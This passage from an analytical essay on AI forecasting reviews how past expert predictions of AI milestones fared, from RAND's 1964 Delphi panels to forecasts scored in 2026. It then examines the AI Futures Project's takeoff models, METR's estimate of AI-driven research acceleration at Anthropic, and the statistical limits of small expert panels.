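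A low forecast in 2015 may have been reasonable. The error was likely in the probabilities for the later stages, because a candidate who has passed four difficult tests is probably stronger than he seemed, so his chances of passing the fifth should go up. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that people tend to give each stage a middling probability, so anyone can make almost any outcome look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages. He advised against using the method at all.

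*Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* (2023) is an AI forecast with this structure. It multiplies about ten probabilities, ranging from 16% to 95%, and gets 0.4%. None of them has to be extreme to produce a result this low, since ten probabilities of 58% have the same product. A critic in the comments called the argument needlessly "conjunctive", meaning that it requires many things to go well separately when success in one could make up for failure in another, as cheaper chips could for less efficient algorithms. The critic compared this to adding up five bell-curve quantities. The total has a one in two chance of being above average, but requiring every quantity to be above its own average lowers the chance to one in 32.

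One of the forecasters replied that each probability was conditional on success in the earlier steps. This answers the objection about Silver's later stages if the forecasters raised their estimates enough. It doesn't fully answer the objection about trade-offs, because each step can still require something that a strong result elsewhere would make unnecessary.

Forecasters can make similar mistakes about takeoff. Suppose a sceptic thinks a one-year takeoff needs three quick steps and gives each a 60% chance. Multiplying these gives 22%, but only if the steps are independent. If they are strongly correlated, the chance that all three are quick could be close to 60%. A takeoff could also still fit within a year if one step were slow and the other two very quick.

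*AI 2027* avoids the worst of this because it adds durations and links them. In a simulation where x is only one year, the next step takes people about two years instead of 19. Still, dividing takeoff into milestones lengthens it in some ways. Only the step from SC to SAR has an explicit chance of taking no time, and work on a later milestone can't start until the earlier one is finished. The simulation also keeps computing power fixed throughout each step, even one that lasts decades. Organisers could test how much the division matters by asking one group of experts about the three steps and another about the whole time from SC to ASI. If both groups understood the question in the same way, a large difference between their totals would come from the method rather than from what they know about AI.

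## How earlier expert estimates of AI progress turned out

Since the 1960s, experts have predicted when AI would reach various milestones, and forecasters can now check some of those predictions. The early forecasts mostly gave dates that were too soon, while recent ones have mostly given dates that were too late, in one case by almost three decades.

### RAND's 1964 panels

One of the first large Delphi exercises took place at RAND in 1963 and 1964. Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire (*Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, 1964). About half of the 82 worked for RAND or advised it. The experts formed six panels on subjects such as scientific breakthroughs, automation and space, and each panel answered four questionnaires about two months apart.

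Gordon and Helmer first asked the automation panel when computers would become the most significant intelligence on Earth, and at least a quarter of the answers were "never". They then switched to a milestone that was easier to check, a machine that could understand a standard IQ test printed in English and score above 150. The panel's final median estimate was 1990, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1984 to 2000.

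No machine could do this in 1990 or 2000. AI that could read such a test in ordinary English arrived only in the 2020s, so the median was at least 30 years too early. The panels also gave years by which they were 90% confident, typically 1.8 times as far away as their 50% years. At that ratio, the panel would have been 90% confident of an IQ-test machine by about 2011.

Two other forecasts are harder to score. The science panel's list, which is in order of median date, puts automated language translators between 1971 and 1975. Crude translation programs existed by then, but good ones didn't arrive until the 2010s. The automation panel's median date for widespread automation of management decisions in industrial and national planning was 1979. Companies handed routine planning to computers gradually and never completely. Gordon and Helmer admitted that they had sometimes asked for an exact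 date for something that was bound to happen gradually.

RAND's own retrospective is more generous. Bauman (2020), in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, lists translators among the predictions that came true, but this means only that they exist now, not that they arrived on time. Bauman also gives an example of a predicted date that was too late. The experts expected the world's population to reach 8 billion in 2100, but it had already reached 7.8 billion by 2020.

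Over the four rounds, the range containing the middle half of the answers to a typical repeated question narrowed to about five-eighths of its original width. The experts' estimates for the IQ-test machine also moved closer together, but they were still off by decades.

Other reviews of old technology forecasts also found over-optimism. *Should we trust the oracle?* (1977), which revisited a 1969 Delphi forecast with its contributors, concluded that the predictions had been over-optimistic. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) found that fewer than half of the American predictions from that period had come true or were on their way to doing so, and that specialists in the relevant field did no better than anyone else. *Futurism's Track Record*, a forum post based on its writer's impressions rather than a systematic count, suggests that futurists have often been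 right about what would become possible but expected it too early.

Albright (2002) assessed 100 technology forecasts for the year 2000 from a 1967 book. About 80% of those on computers and communication were correct, compared with less than about half in every other field. Albright attributed this to steady trends in computing capability and cost, which already existed in 1967 and which forecasters could extend. If he is right, experts should do well at forecasting AI measures with a steady trend and badly at forecasting anything that requires a discovery. The record since 2016 fits this only partly, because forecasters have also been wrong about measures with clear trends.

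### Surveys and tournaments since 2016

Respondents to the 2016 AI Impacts survey gave AI an even chance of translating text as well as a fluent amateur by 2024, and of writing a good high-school history essay by 2026. Language models could do both by 2023. They also expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker by about 2022, but no robot could do this by then.

Repeating a survey doesn't show which forecasts were right. Grace and colleagues kept all the 2016 tasks in their later surveys, whether or not they thought AI could already do them. Most of the forecast dates still moved later. Some tasks had turned out to be hard, but respondents may also have read the descriptions very strictly or not known what AI could already do.

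As of July 2021, there was little sign that forecasters were underestimating AI progress. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, cites an analysis from that month of 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave a clearer result. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) had 80 superforecasters and 89 experts discuss their forecasts in teams, and rewarded them for accuracy and persuasive reasoning. FRI's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, but both underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more.

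One question was about an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a standard AI systems reached in July 2025. The experts had given this a probability of 8.6%, and the superforecasters 2.3%. For three standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, the AI experts had given probabilities of 21% to 44% to the scores AI reached by June 2025, and the superforecasters 7% to 20%.

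Forecasts of more distant milestones from the same tournament are still open. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, reports dates for a single system that could do four things:

- pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to expose it
- answer questions well across many fields
- solve programming problems of the kind used in job interviews
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from at most 100 hours of play.

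The superforecasters' median was 2060, with a 90% interval of 2035 to 2120. The median of nine AI experts was 2046, with an interval of 2029 to 2100. The models of late 2026 can easily handle the general questions and the programming. If a single system can do those and the other two tasks before 2035, the date will be earlier than the superforecasters' interval.

During the tournament, the superforecasters' answers to this question became 38% less spread out, while the AI experts' became 35% more spread out. Hadshar warns that there is little evidence that superforecasters' accuracy on short-term geopolitical questions extends to technical subjects or distant dates. Both groups finished forecasting a month before ChatGPT came out, but the experts still did better on AI.

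### Todd's scoring of the past 18 months

Benjamin Todd made the most recent comparison, checking his own and other people's forecasts against 18 months of AI progress (*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026). Todd co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours and belongs to FRI's expert panel, LEAP.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
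| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% at the end of 2026, well above the average forecast | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long it takes a skilled person | Most forecasters: 3 hours at the end of 2026. Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% at the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
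| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion at the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | about $65 billion, at Anthropic |

Todd found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it by less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. He suggests that a reader who took the leaders' "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well. But most forecasters, including Todd, were right to expect no large effects on economic growth or employment yet.

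He gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025, he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the faster trend and the older, slower one, but the faster trend continued. He also misjudged how test scores rise. On some benchmarks, a rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, so a forecaster who expects the score to keep gaining two points at a time will make forecasts that are far too low.

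LEAP's forecasts from spring 2026 also soon seemed at risk of being too low. The Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists how long a task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 hours for superforecasters. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported that Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

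By then, the superforecasters were no longer the more cautious group. They expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks at the same success rate by 2028, while the experts expected this by 2030. A forecaster who gave superforecasters less weight because of their record in 2022 might therefore be correcting for a difference that no longer exists.

### The Millennium Prize forecasts

Benchmarks consist of problems that somebody has already solved. The Millennium Prize problems are closer to research breakthroughs, because nobody knew how to solve them when experts made their forecasts.

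In 2025, the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of these problems by 2040, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. For 2030, the median was 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. A quarter of the experts gave at least 50% for 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less.

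The over 1,000 respondents to AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, published in September 2026, expected a much longer wait. According to Todd, their median date for AI solving an unsolved problem of this kind was about 2054. The 17 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) were much closer to the LEAP experts. Their median was still December 2035 in June 2026, although that question requires the AI to work independently.

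According to Todd, AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, when OpenAI published a solution to the problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed two months later. The AI Impacts median was therefore about 28 years too late. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and finding new ideas.

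The LEAP question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, accepts the solution. The institute requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Neither of the 2026 solutions can meet that test before late 2028, so the correct answer for 2027 will be "no" even though AI has solved two of the problems. The only earlier solution, of the Poincaré conjecture, took seven years to get from publication to a prize, so the answer for 2030 is still uncertain.

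Dan Mayland, the superforecaster FRI interviewed, had noticed the rule and gave only 2% for 2027, while the median expert gave 10%. Many of the experts must have missed the rule, or forecast the proof rather than the institute's decision. Mayland thought the rule might also have lowered the panel's figure for 2030, since an expert who expected a proof in 2029 should have answered "no" for 2030. Some of LEAP's apparent pessimism may come from the wording, but a two-year delay can't explain the AI Impacts date of 2054.

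Mayland gave 40% for 2030, about twice the panel's median. He was influenced most by a statement from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in early 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. OpenAI solved it first, about 20 months after that statement. Mayland had to judge whether Hassabis was exaggerating, and the experts who dismissed the statement or never saw it missed one of the best clues available.

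### Should forecasters move their dates?

Experts have erred in both directions, so a forecaster can't correct their estimates by always adjusting the same way. The RAND panel expected an IQ-test machine in 26 years, and it took about 60, or 2.3 times as long. AI Impacts' respondents expected the mathematics result in about 29 years, and it took less than two, a sixteenth as long. A forecaster in 2024 who multiplied by 2.3 to correct for RAND's error would have moved the mathematics estimate from 2054 to the 2090s, making it less accurate.

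*AI 2027* assumes that getting from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher would take four years if only humans did the research. Of the same two corrections, one would raise that estimate to about nine years and the other would cut it to about three months. Both are extreme cases, and a forecaster can't tell from the record which kind of mistake the four-year estimate resembles.

Forecasters should also be wary of treating the recent errors as a lasting bias, because early surprises are easier to see than late ones. Suppose an expert gives each of 100 milestones a 10% chance of happening within two years and an even chance within 20. If the expert is right, about ten will have happened after two years, all much earlier than their median dates. Anyone who looks only at those ten will conclude that the expert expected progress to be far too slow. The same problem applies to the Millennium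 Prize result, which is famous because it happened.

This problem affects benchmark questions with fixed dates less, but Todd scored the forecasts in October 2026. By then, a forecast for December could already have proved too low, but not too high. His forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of the year may turn out to be too high.

The recent misses are also closely related, because mathematics scores, programming scores and revenue all rise when models improve quickly. Todd's results are therefore closer to one large miss than to half a dozen separate ones.

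The case for wider intervals is stronger because it doesn't depend on the direction of the error. Progress was too slow to meet RAND's 90% date, but fast enough to land in the last few percent of the superforecasters' distribution. A forecaster should therefore widen the range for a calendar date at both ends, not just add time for unforeseen delays. These cases are too few and too closely connected to show how much to widen it. The correction from software projects, which multiplied the standard deviation by about 1.76, is probably a reasonable minimum.

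#### From calendar dates to research times

It's much less clear what we can conclude from the record about human-only time. The recent forecasts were all tied to calendar dates, so an expert could have badly underestimated the FrontierMath scores just because they didn't foresee how much AI companies would spend on chips.

The Millennium Prize results have the same limitation. They show that AI can find mathematical ideas that people had missed, which is a reason to expect a high progress multiplier for that kind of research. But they don't show whether mathematicians without AI would have needed ten more years or a hundred to prove the Riemann hypothesis. AI research also depends on slow experiments, which mathematics doesn't need.

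The AI Impacts surveys asked about takeoff, but nobody can score the answers until machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. In 2023, the median respondent thought there was a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at every profession within two years of that point, and a 60% chance within 30 years. The medians in 2016 were 10% and 50%. Between the two surveys, respondents brought forward the date for machines doing every task by 14 years, but they hardly changed their view of how quickly AI would then pull ahead.

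## Which guesses measurement has replaced

In April 2025, almost every number in *AI 2027*'s takeoff forecast came from guesses and small surveys. Lifland said on AXRP that the forecast mainly explained the team's reasoning, because changing the scenario's dates would have meant a lot of rewriting. Since then, the AI Futures Project has built a model that calculates dates partly from data, and METR has estimated how much AI is speeding up research at one company. This evidence covers the period before AI research is fully automated, and forecasts of what happens afterwards still depend on judgement.

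### The December 2025 model

The AI Futures Project published its new model on December 30, 2025. The model simulates how a company's computing power, staff and AI systems together improve its software. It estimates when the automated coder will arrive, how long AI will then take to match the best human researcher's taste and become an SAR, and how fast AI will improve once people no longer contribute.

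The model predicts when the automated coder will arrive by extending METR's trend in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. METR measured the trend through tests, but the forecaster has to guess the task length at which AI could replace all of a company's coders. Kokotajlo's median guess was three years of human work. The model then adjusts the trend for AI's help with research and for slower growth in computing power and staff. It also assumes that each doubling in task length comes more easily than the last, because an AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length would have no upper limit on task length.

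Research taste has much less data behind it. The model needs three inputs:

- how much more the best researcher gets from each experiment than the median researcher does
- how quickly AI's taste improves as AI becomes more capable
- how quickly good ideas get harder to find.

To estimate how quickly AI's taste would improve, the project looked at how quickly AI had moved through the range of human performance on other measures and assumed a similar pace.

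These inputs replaced the human-only time used in the April forecast, which implied that each doubling of AI's effect on research speed would take about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the new model, with no extra computing power or better coding, the median was 1.2 times. If the first doubling takes three months, ten doublings take about ten months at the old ratio and six and a half years at the new one. The slowdown was far from certain, since doublings still got faster in 38% of the project's simulations.

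The new model also moved full automation of coding three to five years later. With Lifland's median inputs, the old model had predicted an SC in January 2027 or September 2028, depending on whether the growth in task length itself sped up. The new one predicted December 2031. The project divided the five-year difference roughly as follows:

- **AI's help before the SC:** two years, from allowing for diminishing returns and expecting less help.
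- **Growth in computing power and staff:** one year, from projecting slower growth in both.
- **Computing power for experiments:** one year, because the old model had left it out.
- **Other inputs:** one year, mostly from new estimates of how task length would grow.

Only about 0.6 years of the total came from AI doing worse than expected on METR's tasks. The forecasters mostly changed their minds because they found problems in their own reasoning.

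They also adjusted the model's answers by hand. Lifland moved the median for the automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of training data. Kokotajlo kept the model's median but widened the range on both sides.

### The revisions of April and August 2026

In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They did so partly because they had better data. METR (2026) had revised its tests in January, which cut its estimate of the doubling time of task length since 2024 from 109 days to 89. Newer models had stayed on this fast trend. Kokotajlo lowered his own estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland lowered his to 4.5.

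Kokotajlo also cut the task length needed for an automated coder from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, though no test had shown that one year would be enough. If the task length AI can handle doubles steadily every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months, a third of his total revision.

The trend was also becoming harder to measure. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the test suite. At four months per doubling, the ends of that interval are 15 months of progress apart.

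Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other ways to date the automated coder that August. One extends AI companies' revenue. The other extends coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. They preferred uplift because it is easier to say how much uplift full automation would bring than how long a task it would require. If uplift is now u, the automated coder arrives at an uplift of U, and u − 1 doubles every D months, then

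months until the automated coder = D × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1))

Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a threshold of 20. These give about 21 months, or spring 2028.

The starting figure of 2 was a compromise between conflicting evidence. METR's controlled experiment had suggested 1.04 to 1.2, and Anthropic's staff had reported 4. Starting from 1.2 would put the automated coder in spring 2029, and starting from 4 in autumn 2027. Neither source is reliable. METR (2026) had warned in February that its experiment probably understated the speed-up because developers unwilling to work without AI did not take part. It also warned that the experiment couldn't accurately time people who ran several AI agents at once.

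Other estimates from 2026 didn't settle the matter:

- *My picture of the present in AI* put the speed-up for engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6, up from 1.4 at the start of the year.
- In the May survey by METR, respondents said AI had made them three times as fast but had raised the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2 times.
- Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If that code was as good and as concise as before, Kwa calculated, AI coding tools had more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagreed.

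Kokotajlo became slightly more confident when he noticed that task length, uplift and revenue all gave him about the same date. But he had chosen the inputs for all three methods, and the forecasters acknowledged that they might have unconsciously favoured values that fitted their existing views. Combined revenue can also mislead, because its growth rate can rise even when no company's own rate does. Todd (2026) pointed out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold, so the total grows faster as Anthropic's share of it rises. Overall, the August update made the forecasts only slightly earlier.

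### METR's estimate for Anthropic

The evidence that changed these forecasts most came in November. METR staff had worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, holding about 15 interviews and studying internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

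The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. METR estimated that this score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate was 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its competitors' models.

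Outsiders can't easily check the result, because the case for a lasting acceleration depends on models that Anthropic hasn't released. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a one-time jump at Claude Mythos Preview followed by progress at the old rate.

#### From twice as fast to an AI effect of 1.7

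Faster progress may have causes other than AI. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best scores on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. AI was giving researchers little help then, so new training methods alone can evidently speed up progress this much. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so this speedup doesn't inflate METR's figure, but a similar one could have happened in 2025.

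METR thought other factors had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, "perhaps" 80%, but called this very uncertain. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Simple arithmetic gives about the same answer. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling on a log scale, it speeds up progress by a factor of 2^0.8, or 1.74. Taking 80% of the extra 0.9 in the index result gives 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or 1.72.

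The answer depends on both judgements:

| Overall acceleration | AI's effect if its share is 50% | AI's effect if its share is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 2.4 |

According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. He would have been about right if the true factor were 1.4, the figure METR got for all developers. These figures use the log scale.

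METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the published version, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the removed material included METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the full version.

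Anthropic and METR also read some of the same evidence differently. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

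The headline figure is itself an expert judgement. Brinsa describes it as the view of most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment, a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They knew far more about the company's research than an outside panel would, and they were judging something that had already happened. But they had all seen the same evidence, so they could have made the same mistakes.

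### The November forecast

On November 10, five days after METR published its estimate, all the forecasters on the AI Futures Project's update said an SAR would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately and substantially slowed AI development. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Until then, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given only a 50% chance that an SAR would arrive before 2029.

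The new dates resemble those in *AI 2027*, but the milestone is easier, because an SAR no longer has to meet the 30-fold requirements.

METR's estimate came as a surprise to the forecasters. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November 2026. They tried several other methods alongside it:

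| Method | Date of the SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each gain in test scores on research speed | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the model's simulations with an AI effect of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

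The earliest date is the least convincing, because so few simulations matched METR's estimate that the result depends on unusual cases, and because the model had just made a bad prediction. The forecasters looked for the cause of the error but reached no firm conclusion. When they also required the simulations to have an AI effect of 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later, because that implied the effect was growing more slowly.

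The other methods are simpler, and most leave out any further acceleration from automation, which would make their dates too late. But they depend heavily on data from Anthropic, and staff may overestimate how much AI helps them. Five methods that agree on 2027 or 2028 therefore provide much less evidence than five independent measurements would.

### What nobody has measured

Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed in 2025 that software normally provides half of AI progress. On that assumption, an overall speed-up of 1.7 corresponds to a progress multiplier of 2.4, or somewhat more after allowing for diminishing returns. They gave an SC a multiplier of 5, about twice as high, and an SAR a multiplier of 25, about ten times as high.

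The effect on researchers is larger. Cotra calculates that doubling overall progress requires software to improve about 2 to 3 times as fast, after allowing for uncertainty about AI's share. If labour and computing power matter equally for finding improvements, the speed of software progress grows with the square root of labour, so researchers would have to work 4 to 9 times as fast. Cotra raises this to about 10 to allow for ideas getting harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally reported a factor of about 12. This partly supports the calculation, but self-reports have been a poor guide to AI's effect, and Cotra calls the figure of 10 very uncertain.

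Nobody has observed a multiplier of 25 or more, let alone the 250 and 2,000 assumed for later milestones. Researchers at Anthropic still direct much of the work, so their experience doesn't show how fast research would go without them. Progress could speed up sharply once AI no longer has to wait for people, or limited computing power could hold it back.

P-Zero Research has begun to measure AI's research taste using tasks with checkable answers. In early results, Claude Opus 5 did about as well as expert humans. Lifland and Halstead drew on these results in August, and Lifland slightly raised his estimates of how fast AI's taste improves and how far the best researcher is ahead of the median one. But choosing a good experiment in a test with a known answer may be easier than choosing a research direction that will pay off in a year. The results also can't show how quickly taste would improve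 once AI had passed the best people.

No measurement covers human-only time either. The forecasters can model taste instead, but they still need to know how hard the remaining discoveries are. The model assumes a link between the periods before and after full automation. Inputs that make AI more useful before full automation often make it more useful afterwards, and the forecasters also built in a correlation between progress in coding and progress in taste. Selecting simulations that match METR's estimate therefore tends to speed up the forecast for later stages too, although METR observed nothing about those stages. In December 2025, Kokotajlo wasn't sure that early automation makes a fast takeoff more likely. He suggested that if automation came later, companies would have more computing power by then, which could make takeoff extremely fast.

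### Where forecasters disagree now

METR's report changed many forecasts, some more than others. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, says that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Cotra warns that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, is more cautious. He puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and says he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

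Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion published on November 27, he gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, but that date isn't directly comparable with the AI Futures Project's 2027, because an SAR has to automate only AI research and the project's date assumes that nobody deliberately slows development.

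Erdil and Kokotajlo mainly disagree about whether AI could keep improving itself with a fixed supply of chips and little new outside data. Erdil doubts the evidence justifies much confidence that such a feedback loop would continue through many rounds of improvement, and gives it a 10–20% chance over the next three years. METR's estimate can't settle the disagreement, because it covers a year in which people still did much of the research and computing power kept growing.

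Some sceptics are forecasting something other than when an SAR will arrive. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) takes AI's ability to improve itself seriously but argues that no milestone inside a laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. He could be right about that even if an SAR arrives in 2027.

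## Whether a small panel can support a confident timeline

A takeoff timeline that rests on a few experts' answers deserves confidence if five premises are true:

1. The experts all answered the same question.
2. Their knowledge helps them answer it.
3. Their errors are independent, or the forecaster can correct for them.
4. The calculation carries all the uncertainty through to the final date.
5. The range that remains is narrow.

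A forecaster may be confident about a date, giving a range of a year or two, or about a probability, such as a 60% chance that takeoff lasts less than three years. A weather forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain doesn't know whether it will rain, but has enough past forecasts to know that 30% is about right. Someone who claims only a well-founded probability of a fast takeoff doesn't need the narrow range, but still needs the other four premises.

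### Do the experts know the answer?

Kokotajlo and Lifland, rather than a panel, chose many of the numbers in *AI 2027*'s takeoff forecast. Each chose some of the inputs, and they had no time to estimate all of them independently. They describe the result as closer to Kokotajlo's view than to Lifland's.

FutureSearch did answer some of the same questions, including when the superhuman coder (SC) would arrive. Schwarz, who took part, explains in *Superhuman Coders in AI 2027 - Not So Fast* (2025) that FutureSearch adopted the other forecasters' definition and method. It also roughly agreed with them about how soon AI would match the best people on RE-Bench, the set of day-long research tasks. Even so, its median for the SC was 2033, compared with 2030 for Lifland and 2028 for Nikola Jurkovic, another of the forecasters. They disagreed about how long the remaining problems would take:

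| What AI would still need after RE-Bench | FutureSearch | The other forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| To make large changes to very large programs | 11 months | 3 months |
| To work without feedback such as automatic tests | 18.3 months | 4.5 months |
| To become cheap and fast enough | 13.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Everything else, such as communication between AI agents | 14.7 months | 4.3 months |

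These add up to almost five years for FutureSearch and about a year and a half for the others. An exact question prevents misunderstandings, but people who understand it can still disagree by years.

AI researchers' knowledge also helps with some inputs much more than others, and least with AI far beyond the human range. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed how good a researcher could be by analogy with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted a long time will probably last about as long again. They suggested that the best possible human researcher might be as far above today's geniuses as they are above their ordinary peers. They called this highly speculative, and compared themselves to a caveman who wades into the sea until he can't stand, then wonders how deep it gets miles from shore.

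The step from SC to superhuman AI researcher (SAR) takes up over 40% of the median calendar time, so a defender of the forecast could reply that the later steps matter less. This helps only partly, because researchers' experience is relevant to how much an SC would speed up that step, but not to the four years that people would supposedly need without it.

### What a few answers show about a whole field

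Suppose an organiser picks n researchers at random and asks each for an estimate. Each has an even chance of answering above the median opinion in the field. The field's median falls outside the panel's range only if everyone answers above it or everyone answers below it, so the chance that the range contains it is

1 − 2(1/2)ⁿ

A small panel can easily miss a minority view. If 10% of researchers hold some view, the chance that a randomly chosen panel of n researchers includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, or about 41% for a panel of five.

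| Randomly chosen experts | Chance that their range contains the field's median opinion | Chance of including a view that 10% hold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 10% |
| 3 | 75% | 27% |
| 5 | 94% | 41% |
| 8 | 99% | 57% |
| 25 | nearly 100% | 93% |

The panel's range may be too wide to be useful. The five researchers who imagined a company of copies gave speed-ups from about 1.5 to 20. Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied the panel's average by five to get a progress multiplier for the SAR, and doing the same to the lowest and highest answers gives 7.5 and 100. With the other inputs unchanged, the median lengths of the three steps add up to about two years for the lowest answer and about four months for the highest.

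The poll on computing power has a similar problem. Respondents thought that with a tenth of the computing power, research would go at 20% to 100% of its normal speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland extended those answers to a thirtieth of the computing power and used a starting figure of 7, but the range of answers gives figures from about 3 to 30.

The formula also applies only to expert opinion. A panel of five may have a 94% chance of bracketing what the field thinks, but the whole field can be wrong. RAND's 1964 panel expected the IQ-test machine decades too early, and it could have made that error even if it had represented its field perfectly.

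#### Selection

The panels behind the takeoff forecast consisted mostly of friends, professional contacts and AI safety researchers on Slack, and none was a random sample. People who know somebody forecasting a fast takeoff may be more likely than other researchers to expect one. If so, recruiting more people in the same way would make the estimate more precise without correcting the bias.

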